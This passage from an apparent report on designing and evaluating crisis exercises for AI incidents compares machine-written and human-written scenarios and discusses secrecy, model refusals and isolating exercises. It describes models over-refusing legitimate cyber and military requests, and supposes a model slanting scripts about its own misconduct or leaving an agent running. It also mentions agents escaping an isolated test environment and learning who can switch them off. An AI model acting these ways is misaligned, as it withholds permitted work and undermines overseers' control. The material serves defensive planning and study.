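The two standards can conflict. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) distinguishes signs of a test that come from the surroundings, such as inconsistent tools, from signs that come from the task, such as unusual authority or conflicting goals. Designers can freely remove the first kind, but removing the second may remove what the exercise is meant to test. After Anthropic made its scenarios more realistic, Claude models voiced suspicion less often (the median drop was 47.3%). But some models also took less initiative, apparently because they missed the planted opportunity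 to misbehave, which now came late and amid routine material.

If the participants in a human exercise miss a clue, that could be a useful result or a failure, depending on the objective. If the planner hides a sign of the theft among 40 ordinary alerts and nobody sees it, the company has learned something about its monitoring. But if the objective was to practise the call to the government, the team has spent the morning without practising it. The exercise controllers can keep a second, more obvious inject ready for this case.

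Ahlqvist and colleagues found that making tests more realistic also made them drift from their purpose. The drift was greatest with GPT-5.5, where the score for keeping to the purpose fell from 0.88 to 0.73. The critic caused the drift: GPT-5.5's criticisms took the test's specific goal into account only 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. A planner who asks a model to make a draft more believable should include the training objectives in the request.

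They also spent a similar amount of computing on much longer tests, with more attempts in each. The most troubling of these attempts drew out more bad behaviour than the realistic tests did, even though they looked less real. The realistic tests found different problems. Sonnet 4.6 refused openly harmful requests, but went along more often when the harm was part of routine work from a plausible colleague. A company has reason to run both kinds of exercise, because a slow-building incident tests whether staff notice it, and an obvious one tests what they can do about it.

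Unlikely events can be especially good at exposing gaps. Suppose an exercise puts both people who can revoke an agent's access on the same delayed flight. An expert might score this 3 out of 10 for realism, but it would quickly show that nobody else has the password. The same gap would matter in a more likely situation, such as when one of them is asleep and the other has left the company.

### Do exercises improve the real response?

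The best evidence that an exercise is useful would be a better response to a real emergency. Researchers have very little such evidence, even in medicine, where exercises are routine. Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025) call this an underdeveloped area of research in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*. Their review covered how to design exercises, and only six of its 15 studies gave enough information to meet more than half of the quality criteria.

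Evaluators often use the Kirkpatrick model, which has four levels: how participants reacted, what they learned, whether they later behaved differently, and whether the organisation's results improved. Prashanth and colleagues added a fifth level, performance during the exercise, which shows what people can do but not whether they will do it later. They applied these levels to 13 studies of tabletop exercises for emergencies with many casualties.

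| What the researchers measured | Studies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Participants' reactions | 10 |
| Knowledge or confidence | 10 |
| Performance during the exercise | 8 |
| Behaviour in later work | 2 |
| Results for the organisation | 3 |

One of the two studies of later behaviour is Skryabina and colleagues' work on the Manchester Arena bombing, which killed 22 people on 22 May 2017. Two months before the bombing, the region's health services had held two exercises on large attacks, a tabletop exercise called Elsa and a real-time exercise called Socrates. In Socrates, ambulance and hospital staff practised distributing 187 imaginary casualties from a suicide bombing and shooting at Manchester airport. Both exercises used a new plan for how many patients each hospital should take, and the services followed that plan on the night of the bombing.

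Skryabina and colleagues surveyed 86 health workers, nearly all of whom had worked on the response in Manchester, and interviewed 21. Of those who had attended Socrates, 86% said it had made a difference to their response, compared with 38% of those who had attended Elsa. In the interviews, one responder said they had learned to keep operating theatres free for head injuries, and another said that hospitals already knew how many patients to expect, so ambulance control didn't have to phone round.

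People who had taken part in an exercise felt better trained than colleagues who hadn't (an average of 3.61 against 3.06), but they rated their own performance hardly any higher (4.06 against 3.94), a difference that chance could easily explain. They were also no clearer about their roles. The exercises may have helped everyone, since some people without training followed colleagues who had it, but the survey can't show whether they did.

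Skryabina and colleagues' evidence consists of what people said about themselves months later, although they call it "strong" and "objective". The survey didn't measure treatment times or patients' outcomes, and people chose whether to answer. The 38% for the tabletop exercise comes from only 13 people, and most of those at Elsa were commanders, while most of the survey's respondents did hands-on work. The figures therefore don't show that talking through an incident is less useful than practising the response.

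The circumstances were also unusually favourable, because the real attack closely resembled the rehearsal and came eight weeks after it. One participant wasn't sure the training would have worked as well after six months. An AI company can't expect its rehearsal to be as similar or as recent when it faces an incident that nobody has seen before.

Evidence from other countries supports the same conclusion and has the same weakness. According to *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*, countries that had held joint exercises reported that the exercises improved their response to the 2009 flu pandemic. Participants in the exercises that the paper itself evaluates rated them lowest for identifying key gaps, which is a large part of what an AI company would want from an exercise.

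Exercises probably help, at least when they are recent and closely resemble the real event, but nobody knows by how much. There is no comparable study of an AI incident.

### A scoring sheet

The sheet below separates the kinds of realism from each other and from usefulness. Planners can fill in the first six lines before the exercise, except for the count of unanswered questions. That count and the remaining lines require players to take part. The limits in the last column are suggestions that no study has tested.

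| What to check | Measure | Reason to worry |
|---|---|---|
| Technical facts | Errors found when an engineer and a lawyer check every claim against the company's documents and the law | Any error in an expected response |
| Chain of causes | Contradictions found by a reader who rebuilds the timeline from the script | Any that a player could notice |
| Information gaps | Claims that the recipient couldn't know yet; players' questions that real staff could answer but control can't | Any of the first, or more than two of the second |
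| Decisions | Share of injects for which two experts, working separately, name the same decision and see at least two defensible choices | Under half |
| Pressure | Minutes allowed for a decision, divided by the minutes that a real deadline or past incident allowed | Over 2, unless the planner wants a slow discussion |
| Resemblance to real records | Win rate against messages from real emergencies, next to the rates those messages get against each other | Lower than every real emergency |
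| Players' involvement | Remarks per hour about the exercise instead of the incident | A rise as the exercise goes on |
| Players' influence | Number of decisions that changed a later event | None, if the exercise is a wargame |
| Test delivered | Share of objectives for which players reached the decision they were meant to practise | Under 100% |
| Gaps found | Faults that have an owner and a date for the repair, and the share repaired by the next exercise | No faults, or the same fault twice |
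| Later performance | Time taken for the same task in an unannounced test after three and 12 months | No faster than staff who didn't take part |

It's better not to add the lines up, because a script with excellent facts and a high win rate could earn a good total even if it tested none of its objectives. A good score also doesn't justify writing that the exercise "validated" the incident plan, since one team coping with one scenario doesn't prove that the plan works. Weuve and colleagues list that claim of validation among the failures of analysis.

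Companies will be most tempted to skip measuring later performance, but for some tasks it is easy to do. For example, a manager can start a harmless test agent, tell the duty officer to stop it, and time how long it takes to withdraw all of the agent's permissions.

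## Machine-written scenarios tested against human-written ones

Few researchers have given judges or players machine-written and human-written scenarios side by side. Their tests come from cybersecurity and medicine, and most used models that are now old. Players in one large cyber exercise rated the two kinds about equally. In medicine, a model's drafts matched published scenarios only after experts had corrected them.

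### Five scripts for one exercise

Zacharis and Patsakis (2022), in *AiCEF*, ran one of the earlier comparisons. AiCEF is a set of programs that builds scenarios from news reports of real cyberattacks:

1. Software trained on 2,000 articles labels the words in a report that identify the attacker, the attack and the victim.
2. A scoring rule drops reports with too few labelled details to make an incident.
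3. The software compares the incident with the known habits of hacking groups and suggests details from the closest match.
4. The planner chooses how many incidents to combine, and the software arranges them into an outline of an events list.
5. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, expands a few sentences of background into a longer story.

In the study's published example, GPT-2 turned two sentences about an invented hacking group into a list of six targets. The list mentions an unexplained "Energysubsidiary" that both invests in energy firms and is the sector's largest customer. Any current model would write better background, so the study is now more useful for its design than for its results.

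Four planners, all with strong cybersecurity backgrounds, each wrote a scenario to the same brief. Two had planned exercises before. One experienced and one inexperienced planner used AiCEF after taking a course on it, and the other two used ordinary tools such as Google. A script then ran AiCEF without a planner to produce a fifth scenario. Sixteen judges from 12 European countries scored all five without knowing who had written them, and guessed whether each came from a human, an AI or both.

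| Author | Time | Guessed "human" | Guessed "human and AI" | Guessed "AI" | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced planner | 2 h | 1 | 13 | 2 | 1 |
| Inexperienced planner | 2 h 35 min | 9 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Experienced planner with AiCEF | 1 h 20 min | 0 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| Inexperienced planner with AiCEF | 2 h 10 min | 1 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| AiCEF alone | 20 min | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The two scenarios that planners wrote with AiCEF got the highest scores. The automated scenario scored about the same as the inexperienced planner's unaided work. It did well on technical depth and the relevance of its events, but worse on complexity and the description of the attacker. Zacharis and Patsakis conclude that even a novice with AiCEF outperforms an experienced planner.

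One planner per condition isn't enough to support that conclusion, because the scores would look the same if the novice who got AiCEF happened to be the better writer. The times have the same problem. AiCEF seems to have saved the experienced planner 40 minutes and the inexperienced one 25, but the two people who used it differed by 50 minutes. Of the 16 judges, three had no exercise experience and five had worked only on small exercises. The judges scored the scripts by reading them, so the study doesn't show how any of the five scripts would have worked with players.

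### What the judges guessed

The 16 judges got 34 of 80 guesses right. Shuffling their answers at random among the scripts would give about 27 correct guesses, and answering "human and AI" every time would give 32, because that was the right answer for two of the five scripts. The judges therefore did slightly better than chance, but hardly better than they could have done without reading the scripts.

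Fifteen of the 16 judges wrongly thought an AI had helped with the experienced planner's script, and 13 of them gave the same wrong answer. Random guessing is unlikely to produce that much agreement. The judges seem to have shared a mistaken idea of what AI-assisted work looks like, perhaps because they expected software to produce the more polished scripts.

Zacharis and Patsakis are right that the judges couldn't identify the automated script, since only five of 16 did, about as many as would by guessing at random. But a script that seemed human didn't necessarily score well. Nine judges correctly attributed the inexperienced planner's script to a human, yet it wasn't among the two best.

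A follow-up, *Integrating AI-driven threat intelligence and forecasting in the cyber security exercise content …* (Zacharis, Katos and Patsakis, 2024), used many more writers but a worse scoring method. Twelve exercise planners and 14 security specialists from the energy sector wrote 110 short scenario outlines, and the software wrote 55. AiCEF's own counter gave each outline up to 150 points for details such as the attacker's name, the malware and the technology affected. The planners averaged 74 points, the energy specialists 50 and the software 150. But the software writes its outlines by filling in a template with the kinds of detail that the counter looks for, so it was almost certain to score higher.

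The researchers also compared the terms in the outlines with those in three published reports on threats to energy companies. They divided the number of terms two lists shared by the number of distinct terms across both. The software scored 0.22 and the human experts, as a group, scored 0.19. The software's outlines therefore matched the reports slightly more closely, but an outline about a threat the reports had missed would lower the score.

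### Machine-written attacks in a live exercise

The strongest comparison comes from Singapore's armed forces. In *AEGIS*, Tung, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested machine-written attacks in CIDeX 2025, a three-day exercise in which teams defended a network with 46 computers and other devices. AEGIS plans the attack the defenders will face. It uses Kimi K2, a model with public weights, and has full access to the exercise network. The software lists the programs on each machine, looks up their published weaknesses, and tests separately whether each one works there. It then searches for a sequence of working steps that leads from outside the network to the goal. It carries out each step for real and tries another route when one fails.

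Each of the six teams faced the same two human-written attacks and one of two AEGIS scenarios. The players didn't know which scenarios came from AEGIS. The next day, they answered 12 questions about how much they had learned, how engaged they had been, and how believable and challenging each scenario was. Of the 129 people who had faced an AEGIS scenario, 75 gave usable answers.

The average ratings of machine-written and human-written attacks differed by no more than 0.04 standard deviations on any of the four measures. The researchers had decided to count any gap up to half a standard deviation as equivalent, and the 90% confidence intervals ruled out gaps larger than 0.27. This is much better evidence of equivalence than failing to find a difference, because a small study will often miss a real one.

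The human-written attacks took over 11 and 28 machines, compared with three and four for AEGIS. They also used a wider range of techniques and included ways for the attacker to get back in after being removed, which AEGIS doesn't generate. The players' ratings didn't reflect these differences. Tung and colleagues suggest that simpler attacks may be enough for training. That could be true, since defenders see only the traces of an attack and not its plan. But the players may also be poor judges of what they missed, and the researchers asked them about their learning instead of testing it.

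People also helped with the machine-written scenarios. They picked three attack paths from several that AEGIS had generated, and gave it some guidance on avoiding detection. AEGIS wrote only the attack, which corresponds to the hidden course of events in the invented weight-theft exercise. It didn't write anything like the minister's phone call or the lawyer's expected response. An AI company could take the result as encouragement to let a model plan a technical intrusion on a practice network, but the result is much weaker evidence that a model can write a tabletop exercise.

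### Medical scenarios before and after correction

In *Can a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model Be Used to Create Mass Casualty …* (2025), Navarro, Atkinson and colleagues, most of them at the Mayo Clinic, gave GPT-4 national accident and injury data and had it write ten training scenarios for events such as a building fire and a mass shooting. The scenarios included 62 invented patients. Two reviewers certified in advanced trauma care scored the scenarios out of 100 with a published checklist that covers objectives, tasks, the course of events, debriefing and resources.

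The model's drafts had a median score of 78.5, compared with 94 for two published human-written scenarios. After reviewers commented and the drafts were revised, their median rose to 94.

An extract from the mass shooting scenario shows what changed. In the draft, patients with gunshot wounds to the abdomen had an ultrasound and then a CT scan, regardless of the ultrasound result. The revised version limits the scan to patients whose ultrasound found nothing, and sends unstable patients with a positive chest ultrasound straight to the operating room. It also adds the hospital's procedure for massive blood transfusion. The draft read smoothly and covered the right subjects, but it made mistakes about what the team should do and in what order. In an exercise for an AI company, those mistakes would appear in the column of expected responses.

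The comparison used only two published scenarios, which are too few to represent human work. They were also finished products, while the model's scenarios were first drafts, and a surgeon's first draft might also score below 94. Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that the checklist doesn't measure how well a scenario trains people to sort casualties, share scarce resources or work together under pressure. They call their work a feasibility study but also write that they showed "non-inferiority", which would need a test designed for that purpose and far more human-written scenarios.

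The second round of scoring is a particular problem because the paper doesn't identify who did it. If the two original reviewers scored the revisions, they were partly judging whether the revisions followed their own advice. In future work, the researchers plan to use independent raters who don't know a scenario's origin. The paper also gives two figures for how well the raters agreed on the published scenarios, 1.00 in the abstract and 0.667 in the results, but neither is very informative with only two scenarios.

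*Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education* (Zouakia, Szymczak and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 72 studies of model-written teaching cases and found the same pattern. Eighteen of the studies covered simulation scenarios, and most of the rest covered exam questions or short patient cases. Nineteen of the 72 compared the models' cases with expert-written material. Experts often found the models' cases plausible, clear and suited to the teaching objectives, but they also repeatedly found wrong treatments, missing patient histories and unlikely timelines. The review concludes that superficial realism was common and that experts usually had to refine a case to make it truly realistic.

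Models matched or beat humans in some comparisons. In a study by Arain and colleagues that the review describes, model-written cases fitted the learning objectives better than the teachers' own, with an average score of 3.0 against 1.25. Qingquan and colleagues found that scenarios a model had revised several times were at least as good as those of clinical mentors. Other comparisons favoured the humans, and several found that model-written exam questions were too easy. Counting how many comparisons each side won would mean little, because Zouakia and colleagues didn't grade the quality of the studies and most of the expert panels had ten members or fewer.

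In the review, Farrag and colleagues found that students' satisfaction with model-written drug-treatment simulations didn't match experts' judgements of their accuracy and safety. This matters for the Singapore exercise too, because learners can enjoy a convincing story without noticing that it teaches them something wrong. AEGIS had some protection against this because it had carried out its attacks on the real exercise network, but nobody can test a lawyer's expected response that way.

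### Measured savings of time and money

Researchers often give speed as the reason for using a model, but few of them measure it. Of the 62 studies in the medical review that evaluated their material, five looked at the time needed to produce cases and one at the cost of drafting them. The three comparisons above offer these figures:

| Study | Without the model | With the model | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
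| Zacharis and Patsakis, experienced planners | 2 h | 1 h 20 min | The course on AiCEF |
| Zacharis and Patsakis, inexperienced planners | 2 h 35 min | 2 h 10 min | The course on AiCEF |
| Tung and colleagues | Up to 30 person-months for two attack paths | "Days" | A count of the hours; the work of building AEGIS |
| Navarro and colleagues | Not measured | Under a minute and about $0.04 per scenario, plus a median of 25 minutes for each reviewer | The work of building the database |

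AiCEF saved a third of the time, or 40 minutes, on a small task. Its 16 judges said they spend an average of 53 hours on the content of an exercise. AiCEF would save almost 18 of those hours if the saving stayed at a third, but only about 1% if it stayed at 40 minutes however long the task was. The experiment can't show which is closer, because nobody wrote a full-sized exercise.

The Singapore figure is much larger, and AEGIS automates slow work, since experts otherwise have to find and test every step of an attack by hand. But the two human-written attacks were also bigger, and part of the 30 person-months went into things that AEGIS left out. An organiser who wanted those things would have to add them by hand. The saving would also be smaller for a tabletop exercise, where no step of the attack has to work on a real machine.

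In the Mayo Clinic figures, nearly all the remaining cost is reviewers' time. At an assumed $100 an hour, two 25-minute reviews cost about $83, roughly 2,000 times the model's four cents. A cheaper model would make no noticeable difference to this total, and a more accurate one could reduce it only if reviewers could safely spend less time checking its work.

### What newer models may have changed

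Much of this evidence is out of date. Of the 72 medical studies, 40 used models from the GPT-4 family and only two used GPT-5 models. In 59 of the 72, the researchers gave the model a prompt but no textbook, guideline or earlier case. A current model given the hospital's own treatment rules would probably avoid many of the errors that the reviewers found.

Models have also become much better at attacking networks. Before building AEGIS, Tung and colleagues had two existing agent programs, both running Claude Sonnet 4.5, try to break into the exercise network without inside knowledge. Neither got from one machine to the next in three attempts each. But in the 2026 incidents, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. An exercise planner with a current model may therefore need less of the surrounding software that made AEGIS work.

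Few recent tests of scenario generators compare them with human authors. Acosta and colleagues, whose ScenarioForge builds training networks, deployed 226 scenarios with 867 separate tasks. All of them passed the technical checks, which show that a scenario runs but not that it is as good as one written by a person. Härer used GLM-5.3, a 2026 model, to write alert descriptions but didn't measure what learners gained from them.

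A newer comparison covers situation reports, the regular summaries that aid organisations issue during a disaster. Control often sends players such reports as injects. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (Kumar, 2026) compared 261 machine-written reports with 121 human-written ones from five real disasters, using a list of 15 kinds of information that a good report contains. On Cyclone Idai, the best machine method scored 0.827 for completeness and the human reports scored 0.821, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The order changed when a different model was the judge.

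The reports did much worse on numbers. Across the three main disasters, the machine-written reports reproduced only 5.4% to 11.0% of the official figures published the same day. A report can have something under every heading and still lack the death toll, so a judge who only asks whether it looks complete will miss the problem. Common automatic measures of text similarity didn't help to identify the complete reports either. In an exercise, the planner invents the official figures and can easily check each number in a report against the hidden course of events.

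### How much carries over to AI incidents

The test closest to AI incidents seems to be *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), which generates risky situations for testing AI agents. Two people rated 160 of its 960 scenarios on realism, fit with the assigned risk, and the design of the agent's tools. They agreed on whether the scenario passed in 147 cases, and noted specific problems in only 13 scenarios, mostly unclear roles or a poor fit with the risk. But the 160 had already passed an automatic filter, and the raters scored them on a scale rather than comparing them with human-written ones. The scenarios also test how an AI agent behaves, whereas a crisis exercise tests how people respond to an incident.

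The need to check expected responses applies most clearly to AI incidents, but the checking is harder. The Mayo Clinic reviewers could correct the order of the scans because trauma medicine has agreed procedures. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, model theft and misalignment incidents "fall largely outside existing frameworks", and there are no clear ways to detect them, trace their cause or remedy them. The agenda lists exercises on such incidents among the work still to be done. A reviewer can still catch a wrong legal deadline, but without agreed procedures may have only an opinion on whether the company should have withdrawn its model by noon.

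AiCEF's method would work poorly for AI incidents for now. Its database held 2,970 articles about cyberattacks, enough to combine details from many cases. A similar database of publicly known AI incidents would be far smaller and depend heavily on the few cases from 2026, so the software would keep producing variations on them. Experienced judges are also scarce. A panel of 16 security experts can draw on years of experience with ordinary break-ins, but few people have handled a rogue agent, and many of those work for the companies whose exercises they would be judging.

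The shortage affects human authors too. An experienced trauma surgeon has a large advantage over GPT-4 when writing about gunshot wounds, but someone writing the first exercise about a misbehaving agent has no such experience. A model might therefore match human authors sooner on AI incidents than it did in medicine, because the humans are worse at writing about them. A tie would then not show that either script was good.

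With six planners, a company can run a better comparison than most published ones. Each planner writes two scenarios, one with a model and one without, and three of them start with the model. The company uses two briefs of similar difficulty and alternates which one is written with the model. It can then compare each planner's time with the model to the same person's time without it, which removes the main fault in the AiCEF study. If the model makes no difference, the chance that all six planners are faster with it is (1/2)<sup>6</sup>, or about 1.6%. The chance that at least five are faster is about 11%, which is too high to rule out luck.

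The time recorded for each script should include all corrections made until it is ready to use. An engineer and a lawyer who did not work on the revisions can then count the errors in the expected responses without knowing which scripts the model helped to write. Beforehand, somebody should add five known errors to a copy of one script and have the same two people check it. If they find only three, they have probably missed errors in the other scripts too.

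## Secrecy, dangerous detail and the line between exercise and reality

A model drafting a script needs details of how the company's defences really work, as do the engineer and the lawyer who check it, so the finished script reveals real weaknesses. The company has to keep the script from the players until they have played it, and keep the weaknesses from thieves until somebody repairs them, which can take months.

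Exercise planners have simple rules for handling paper. CISA (2023) tells organisers to give its planner handbook only to planners and never to players. FEMA's *Safe Exercise Best Practices* (2021), from the US emergency management agency, advises collecting and shredding whatever participants leave behind, but shredding doesn't remove a copy that somebody has pasted into a chatbot.

The after-action report needs the most protection. For the invented weight-theft exercise, it might record that one contractor's account can copy the complete weights without a second person's approval, and that the fix is due in March. If a planner asks another company's model to tidy the wording, that company receives those details.

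### Where the model runs

| | What it exposes | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Outside service | Prompts, documents and answers reach the provider, which may keep them | Little in quality, except where safeguards block a request |
| Model on the company's own machines | Nothing leaves the company, but staff and agents with access to the machine can read it | Usually some quality, because the strongest models are often available only as a service |
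| Classified government system | Only people with clearance can see the material | Many of the people who should check or play the exercise |

With an outside service, the provider's rules on keeping data matter as much as its security. For its most capable models, Anthropic now keeps prompts and answers even from business customers who had arranged for it to keep nothing, though it exempts some. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which gives vetted security professionals fewer blocked requests, also requires data retention unless the organisation has an exemption. An earlier version of Anthropic's rules for the programme also required human review of automated safety flags by default. A script about a break-in could easily set off such a flag, and if the customer is also an AI company, the reviewer would work for a competitor.

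Some government teams have an option between an ordinary service and a classified network. Since November 2026, verified security teams in the US public sector have been able to use Claude Mythos 5.2 in AWS GovCloud, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026). US citizens operate GovCloud, a part of Amazon's cloud that accepts data covered by US arms-export rules. Anthropic offers this access for cyber defence, so a team would have to check whether it may also write exercises there.

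The loss in quality from using a local model depends on the task. A small local model matched GPT-5.6 in ScenarioForge, where software checked every answer, but a stronger model may have more of an advantage in writing a minister's phone call. The hardware need not be expensive, since Snow Globe ran on a consumer graphics card.

On a classified system, a scenario can include what intelligence agencies know about a real opponent. Breaking Defense reports that parts of the US Defense Department, the Energy Department and the intelligence community have asked for classified versions of the Johns Hopkins wargaming tools for this reason. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how well such tools work on classified and unclassified networks. The clearer drawback of a classified exercise is that it can exclude people who should take part, such as an AI company's incident lead, who may have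 no clearance. The US exercise doctrine, *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), recommends separate control rooms when an exercise uses both classified and unclassified information. In the weight-theft exercise, only the 10:15 report from a foreign partner might need the classified room.

Most planners can divide the work between systems. An outside model can write the backstory and the journalist's email from a generic description of an AI company. A local model or a person then adds the real accounts, the table of who can learn what, and the expected responses. The after-action report stays in-house. Changing the names does not make sensitive details safe to send to an outside model, because "Store A lets one contractor copy everything" still describes the weakness, and the provider knows which customer sent it.

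### Leaving out the method

A scenario about a pandemic or a cyberattack could contain instructions that would help somebody cause one, but players rarely need those instructions. Shenk and colleagues summarise their Viral Uplift scenario without describing any method, and it is still clear what the players had to decide.

A planner can test each detail by changing it. If nobody would decide differently after "Agent X" replaced the name of a virus, the name can go. Suppose an AI company wants to rehearse the moment when it first notices a dangerous user. The inject might read:

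> "We have flagged a customer's account. Two outside biologists have read the model's answers. One thinks they would save a skilled person months of work on a dangerous pathogen. The other thinks a good library would have saved them as much time. The customer has saved everything and asked another question this morning."

The players must decide whether to block the account, which would warn the customer, and whether to call the police while the experts disagree. They must also find out whether other customers received similar answers. The inject gives them the possible harm, the experts' confidence and the time pressure, but not the organism, the questions or the answers. A cyber scenario can likewise state that the intruder has controlled the backup server since 03:00 without explaining how.

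An exercise written this way can't test whether the company's own staff would recognise a dangerous answer, because the script gives them the experts' assessment. A few specialists would have to practise that separately, with real examples and much tighter security.

### Refusals and vague answers

Leaving out the method also makes a model's safeguards less likely to interfere. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,390 legitimate requests from an American competition in which student teams defend live networks. Three models from 2024 refused or evaded 12.2% of the requests. The rate was 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for the downloadable Llama 3.3. The models refused or evaded 18.9% of requests about incident response, but none about reading logs.

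Models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest. The percentages imply that only about one request in 20 contained such a word, and those requests may also have been riskier. Models refused 21.8% of requests from students who explained that they were authorised, against 11.6% from those who didn't. When the researchers rephrased requests to remove the explanation, the rate fell to 13.7%. If they rephrased only the refused requests, part of that drop could be luck, since a model may answer on a second attempt what it refused on the first. Even so, a planner shouldn't assume that saying "this is only an exercise" will make a model accept a request.

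Models differ widely in how often they refuse military questions, so the choice of model matters. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models refused up to 98.2% of legitimate questions written by US Army and special forces veterans, and deflected up to 21.3%. In *ARMOR 2025* (2026), which asks multiple-choice questions about lawful military conduct, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 hardly ever refused. Deflections are more dangerous to an exercise than refusals because they are harder to notice, so a vague inject can end up in the script. A planner can check for injects that leave out who did what or give the recipient nothing to decide.

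These studies mostly used older models, and developers now combine stronger safeguards with exceptions for approved users. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's generally available models block most cyber work, but approved users can get one of three levels of access. The right-hand column below is an inference from what each level covers.

| Access | Who can get it, and how fast | What an exercise planner could need it for |
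|---|---|---|
| General | Anyone | A tabletop script about alerts, decisions and phone calls |
| Defense | Organisations and individuals; target of two days | Realistic evidence for players who analyse malware or investigate an intrusion |
| Red Team | Organisations only; target of two weeks, currently longer | A live attack on a practice network |
| Specialized | Organisations only; in-depth review with the US government, no target time | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |

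Most tabletop planners should therefore need no special access. Those who do should apply before they set a date and test their most sensitive injects early, because Anthropic warns that approved users may still get refusals. Anthropic also prohibits extortion at every level, and a filter might mistake an invented ransom demand for a real one. Planners can write the invented demand themselves in five minutes.

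The rules are stricter for consultants. By default, approval covers only work on an organisation's own systems, so a consultancy needs separate approval to do security work for clients. Under the usual arrangement, only the consultancy's staff prompt the model, and the client receives finished documents. The consultancy could deliver a script this way, but it probably couldn't let the client's staff negotiate with a model playing the thief, because Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that customers can prompt. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, including many of the firms that run wargames.

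*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 but continued to bar work such as virology and toxicology. A planner can still ask how hospitals, ministries and an AI company would respond to an outbreak, and those questions make up most of a useful exercise.

### A model that writes about its own misconduct

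Unlike other organisations, AI companies can run their own best model on their own machines, which keeps the material private without loss of quality. But if the exercise is about a misbehaving agent, the model may be writing about itself.

A model that would miss a certain mistake while working may also leave it out of the exercises it writes. It might also tend to blame the contractor, the customer or a wrong setting, or have the company's monitoring catch the problem in time. This could happen without any motive, because the company's own documents probably describe its safeguards favourably, and a model working from them could repeat the claim. A model with a hidden aim could do worse, for example by writing expected responses that leave an agent running. That remains hypothetical, and Anthropic found no such aims behind its incidents of 2026.

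No one seems to have published a test of whether a model treats itself more gently than other models in a crisis scenario. The nearest evidence is that Anthropic initially trusted its models' own account of those incidents, which was about past behaviour rather than scripts.

A company could measure slant directly. Two models, A and B, would each write 100 scenarios about an incident involving A and 100 about one involving B. Judges who don't know the author then record whether the AI itself is at fault. If *p*(*w*, *s*) is the share of scenarios by writer *w* about subject *s* in which it is, then

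slant = [*p*(A, B) + *p*(B, A)] / 2 − [*p*(A, A) + *p*(B, B)] / 2

Suppose model A finds the AI at fault in 40% of scenarios about itself and 60% of those about model B, while B does so in 45% of scenarios about itself and 55% of those about A. The average is 57.5% for scenarios about the other model and 42.5% for scenarios about itself, so the slant is 15 percentage points. The formula cancels out differences in how harshly the two models write and in their reputations. With 100 scenarios in each group, a slant above about 10 points would rarely be due to chance.

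A second model is useful even without this test, as long as it comes from another developer and is given a different task. Models from different companies often produce similar ideas, so asking for a second script may add little. The planner can instead give the second model the draft and ask how the company's AI could be at fault in ways the script rules out. If the draft is too sensitive to share, the planner can run a downloadable model locally.

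People outside the company are the stronger check. A customer's security chief or a government tester has no reason to protect the model's reputation, and may know how an incident looks to its victims. They can judge the cause, the expected responses and the ending from a copy without system names, and they don't need the after-action report. But their access usually depends on the company's goodwill. In September 2026, Anthropic reportedly left the UK AI Security Institute out of pre-release testing for the first time (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). That case concerned a model, but a company could withdraw an invitation to review exercises just as easily. A company that wants the check to last could agree in advance on who reviews every script and attach any objections to the after-action report.

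The company must also keep the script away from its own agents. HSEEP treats planners as "trusted agents" who normally don't play, because a person can't forget the script. A model can both plan and play more safely than a person can, because a new session doesn't contain the script it wrote in an earlier one. This stops being true if the software gives the model a memory of earlier sessions or access to the planners' shared folder. An agent with access to that folder can also find out who can switch it off and how long that takes.

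### Keeping the exercise apart from real operations

On 20 February 1971, an operator at NORAD, the air defence command of the United States and Canada, had three tapes in front of him, one for a weekly test and two for real emergencies, and used an emergency tape by mistake. *National Emergency Message* recounts that American broadcasters received a properly authenticated order to stop their normal programmes. Exercise messages can also be mistaken for real ones. If a player forwards the inject about a stolen model for sale, a customer or a journalist may believe it.

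FEMA advises participants to begin and end every call and message with "this is an exercise." It also recommends having a safety word that pauses or cancels the exercise in a real emergency, and checking that all participants know when to use it. These precautions matter at an AI company because the people taking part in the exercise are often the ones on call for a real incident.

Some tests also need secrecy. In TIBER-EU, a European framework for simulated cyberattacks on financial firms, only a small control team inside the firm knows that a test is happening, according to the ECB. That team is the trusted contact and can stop the defenders if they are about to shut down a real payment system in response to the simulated attack.

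The 1971 mistake shows that labelling the test tape and the real one isn't enough if they are kept side by side. An exercise account should have no permission to send anything through the company's real alert system.

When an AI agent takes part, some of these safeguards become weaker.

| Safeguard | Does it work with an AI agent? | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Marked messages | Not reliably | Software that blocks real actions, whatever the agent believes |
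| Trusted contact | Yes, if that person can cut off the agent | A number that outsiders can call at any hour |
| Stop word | Only as a request | Withdrawal of the agent's passwords and permissions, then a search for anything it left running |
| Isolated network | Yes, until the isolation fails | A check of every route out, and somebody watching the logs live |

Marking an exercise can backfire, because an agent told "this is an exercise" may assume that its real targets are invented too, as happened in Anthropic's tests, whereas a person would still know that the fire brigade's phone number is real. Leaving out the label is also risky, since an agent that handles the company's alerts might respond to an invented theft by cutting off real customers. A real attacker can also type "this is an exercise". The label therefore belongs in the control software, where neither the agent nor an outsider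 can change it, and that software should determine which systems the agent can reach.

Isolation can fail even when nobody leaves a connection open. Anthropic notes that OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. The environment should therefore contain nothing that would be useful outside it, such as working passwords or customer records. Invented companies should also have invented internet addresses. Names ending in ".test" or ".example" are safe because nobody can register them.

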